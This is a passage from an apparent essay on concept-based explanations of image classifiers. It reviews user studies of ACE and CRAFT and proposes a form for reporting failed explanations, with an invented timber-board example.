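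A more complete alternative is to publish the concepts for every class. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes an interactive demonstration that shows the most important concepts extracted from a ResNet for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Users can look up a class that a printed gallery would have left out. But few people will look through all 1,000, so users still need some indication of which classes to distrust.

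### What happens when people use concept explanations

The experiments suggest that concept explanations help people much more with some classes than with others, and sometimes make their judgements worse. Users therefore need warnings.

#### Three tasks, one of which went badly

*CRAFT* tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new images without an explanation. Each participant saw only one type of explanation.

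The first task was to identify a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves. The second was to work out how a classifier distinguishes leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third was to understand the errors of a classifier of kit foxes and red foxes. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds. The full version of *CRAFT* adds maps of where each concept appears in the image.

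| Task | No explanation | ACE | *CRAFT*, concepts only | *CRAFT*, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 71% | 85% | 94% |
| Leaves | 75% | 79% | 85% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 47% | 53% | 52% |

Concepts helped a lot with the huskies and somewhat with the leaves, where the best saliency maps did almost as well (85%). With the foxes, every group that saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. The ACE group scored 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing, although 31 people giving 21 answers each could easily score that low by chance.

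Averaging over the tasks would hide the failure on the foxes. *CRAFT* divides each group's accuracy by that of people without explanations, which gives 1.53 for the huskies, 1.15 for the leaves and 0.87 for the foxes. The mean is 1.18, an 18% improvement, even though accuracy on the foxes was lower with explanations than without. *CRAFT* reports the tasks separately and states that no method beat the baseline on the foxes, which lets readers judge where the method is useful.

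The comparison has weaknesses. Each group had only 22 to 32 people, and the three husky groups add up to 76, although the paper gives a total of 84. The paper lists participants only for the three concept conditions, so the scores without explanations probably come from the earlier study whose design it follows. Differences in recruitment could account for part of the gap. No one tested the fox concepts separately either, so they may have been meaningless, or accurate but too hard to apply.

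#### Concepts that led people to the wrong answer

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, studied a case in which they knew what the network had learned. They generated pictures of two invented animals, each made of eight blocks, that differ in leg position. They also made the animal's colour and block shape correlate with the class, but not its posture or the background. They changed one property at a time and measured the effect on the network's output. Leg position had the largest effect, followed by colour and shape. Changes to the background or posture occasionally flipped a prediction, but in no consistent direction.

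The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to one of three explanations. One group saw concepts from an adapted version of the factorisation method by Zhang and colleagues. Another saw counterfactuals, versions of an image altered to change the classifier's answer. The third saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score. Everyone then marked each of five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The researchers excluded 48 people, mostly for copied answers or serious misunderstandings, which left 192.

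| Property | Does the network rely on it? | Correct with concepts | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with sorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 46% | 100% | 86% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 32% | 82% | 59% |
| Block shape | Yes | 32% | 90% | 93% |
| Background | No | 19% | 79% | 96% |
| Posture | No | 32% | 71% | 70% |
| All five | – | 32% | 85% | 81% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. About 48 of the 59 people who saw concepts called the background relevant, compared with about 3 of the 71 who saw the sorted images. This is the most direct evidence here that a concept explanation can give users a false belief about a model.

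Part of the difficulty is that a highlighted region can't show whether colour or shape matters, since both occupy the same pixels. Many participants also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image. Sixt and colleagues had expected the concepts to do badly and designed the pictures to include such overlaps, so the result may be worse than it would be for a class such as "zebra". They argue, though, that photographs with overlapping features would cause the same trouble.

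The concepts were also weak: even the five that the researchers kept, which correlated most with the class score, had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34. Squaring these correlations shows that each concept alone accounted for 4% to 12% of the variation in the score. Anyone presenting such concepts can calculate these figures beforehand and either warn users or leave the concepts out.

A warning may still have little effect on decisions. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Users might also accept an explanation they know is faulty. It is therefore safer to set a consequence for failed explanations, such as withholding them, than to let users decide whether to accept them.

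#### How much people can take in

Reports of failures also have to be short enough to read. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people. As the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32, the share of concepts that participants recognised in an image fell from 71.7% to 56.8%. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts.

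These were predefined concepts with names, such as "bed" or "lamp". Automatically extracted concepts have no names, so people would probably accept fewer of them. Showing all 25 of ACE's clusters for a class would be close to the limit people accepted for named concepts, and a few concepts with a count of the rest would serve most users better.

Even with only eight concepts, participants predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage. Sorted images also worked well in the study by Sixt and colleagues. Together, these results suggest that plain example images are a reasonable substitute when an explanation has failed.

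None of these experiments compared users who saw labelled failures with users who did not, so the benefit of disclosing failures is an inference. It is based on their findings that concept explanations can mislead people and that the effect depends on the task.

### A reporting form

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend that developers of explanation methods fill in the "explainability fact sheet" proposed by Sokol and co-workers. A user of ACE also needs to know what happened in a particular run on a particular classifier, which the form below covers. Its entries are invented and describe a network that sorts photographs of timber boards into 20 classes.

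| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Classes run | All 20, with 50 discovery images each |
| Choice of displayed classes | Six at random, drawn before the extraction, plus every failing class |
| Settings tried | Four: 10 or 25 clusters, each with grey or white padding. Final choice for all classes: 25 clusters, grey padding |
| Concepts discarded and kept | 500 clusters in total: 264 discarded by the filter, 236 kept |
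| Top-ranked concepts | The five highest-scoring per class: 100 in total, or 85 without the three withheld classes |
| Importance scores | Average and spread over 20 sets of random segments with the same padding |
| Share judged meaningful | 172 of the 236 kept (73%) and 81 of the 100 top-ranked, based on intruder and naming tests with ten raters per concept |
| Failing classes | 3 of 20: wormhole, blue stain, resin pocket |
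| Withheld explanations | All three failing classes |

The second part of the form describes the worst classes individually:

| Class | Recall | Concepts that passed | What went wrong | What users see instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormhole | 94% | 10 of 12 | No concept shows a hole, but retouching the holes lowered the class score in 44 of 50 photographs | A notice and pairs of original and retouched photographs |
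| Blue stain | 90% | 4 of 12 | Mixed clusters with all four settings | A notice and photographs sorted by class score |
| Resin pocket | 61% | 3 of 8 | Mostly background | A notice, the low recall and photographs sorted by class score |

The wormhole entry shows why the form should include more than a pass rate. Ten of its 12 concepts (83%) passed the tests with people, compared with 73% overall, but the explanation still fails because it omits the holes.

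#### Why the form asks for these items

Drawing the displayed classes at random prevents the researcher from picking the most attractive ones. It does not guarantee that a reader will see a failure. With three failing classes out of 20, the chance that six random classes include none of them is

(14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. The form therefore adds the failing classes to the random ones. The random draw shows what a typical explanation looks like, and the entries for the failing classes describe how bad the explanations can get.

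The number of settings tried matters because repeated attempts can produce a good-looking explanation by luck. Suppose each setting independently has a 30% chance of giving a tidy set of concepts for a difficult class. The chance that at least one of four settings does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A researcher who reports only the best setting for each class would make the method look far more reliable than it is. If different classes do need different settings, the form should list them, along with the results from the other settings.

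Reporting pass rates separately for all the concepts kept and for the top-ranked ones shows how much the ranking helps. In the example, 81% of the top-ranked concepts passed, compared with 73% of all those kept, so sorting by importance removed some of the bad ones but left 19 among the top five of their classes. Withholding the three failing classes keeps only some of those 19 from users. The discarded clusters should remain available in a file, because they may include a feature that decides a few predictions.

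### When to withhold an explanation

Some explanations are bad enough that a warning isn't sufficient. It is reasonable to withhold a class's explanation from ordinary users under any of these conditions:

- more than half of its concepts fail the tests with people;
- it omits a telling feature, and editing that feature changes the class score;
- removing the regions of its top concepts affects predictions no more than removing equally large regions elsewhere;
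- the main concepts change when someone repeats the extraction with other images of the class.

The last condition needs some judgement, because two runs may divide the same features differently. If both runs cover the same areas of the photographs, merging the concepts may be enough.

When a report withholds a failed explanation, it should still tell users about the failure. If it leaves the class out, users will assume that the class resembles the others. A short notice can give the reason, such as "No reliable concepts found: the examples had no common theme", and the report can show sorted photographs instead of concepts. If someone has already edited a suspected feature in the photographs, the edited versions are more informative than the sorted ones.

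Developers and auditors should still see the withheld concepts. The melanoma concept that nobody could name apparently showed that the network was responding to differences in staining and scanning, which is an important fault. Removing every unrecognisable concept from all reports would have hidden the only visible sign of that fault. Giving auditors access also makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing but accurate explanation by claiming that the extraction failed.

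### What disclosure costs

The most serious risk of reporting failures is that users may lose trust in good explanations. The size of this risk depends on how specific the disclosure is. Suppose that 80 of 100 classes have good explanations and 20 have bad ones, and a general warning leads users to reject 30 explanations at random. On average, they would reject 6 bad explanations and 24 good ones.

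Now suppose that users who follow labels on individual classes reject 16 of the 20 bad explanations and only 8 of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers are, users can't tell from a general disclaimer which explanations to reject.

Labeling individual classes can make users trust the unlabeled ones too much. In the example, 76 classes have no label, and 4 of them are bad. Users may take the missing label as a guarantee and trust those 4 more than they would if no classes were labeled. The report should therefore describe how thorough the tests were and avoid marking the unlabeled classes as "verified".

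Reporting failures can also give people an excuse to dismiss an unwelcome finding. Someone who knows that ACE sometimes fails might treat the jerseys as another failure, even though the network seems to rely on them. This is a reason to label a concept as failed only after checking it, and to keep "surprising" and "failed" as separate categories.

Testing is fairly cheap for a small classifier. At the earlier estimate of about $35 per class before fees, testing all 20 timber classes would cost about $700, and testing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost about $35,000. A large report would therefore have to test a sample with people and use automated raters for the rest. Reporting failures can also hurt researchers' reputations, because a paper that lists its failing classes can look weaker than a rival that publishes only a gallery. Conferences could reduce this disadvantage by requiring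 everyone to use the same form.

An experiment could measure both the benefit of disclosure and the loss of trust. One group would see explanations without warnings, a second would see a general warning, and a third would see labels on the failing classes. Each group would get the same mix of good and bad explanations and decide which ones to rely on. The main measures would be how many bad explanations people accepted and how many good ones they rejected. Sixt and colleagues estimate that a study like theirs, comparing one type of explanation with the sorted images, would cost about £1,400, so most research teams should be able to afford even a version with three groups.
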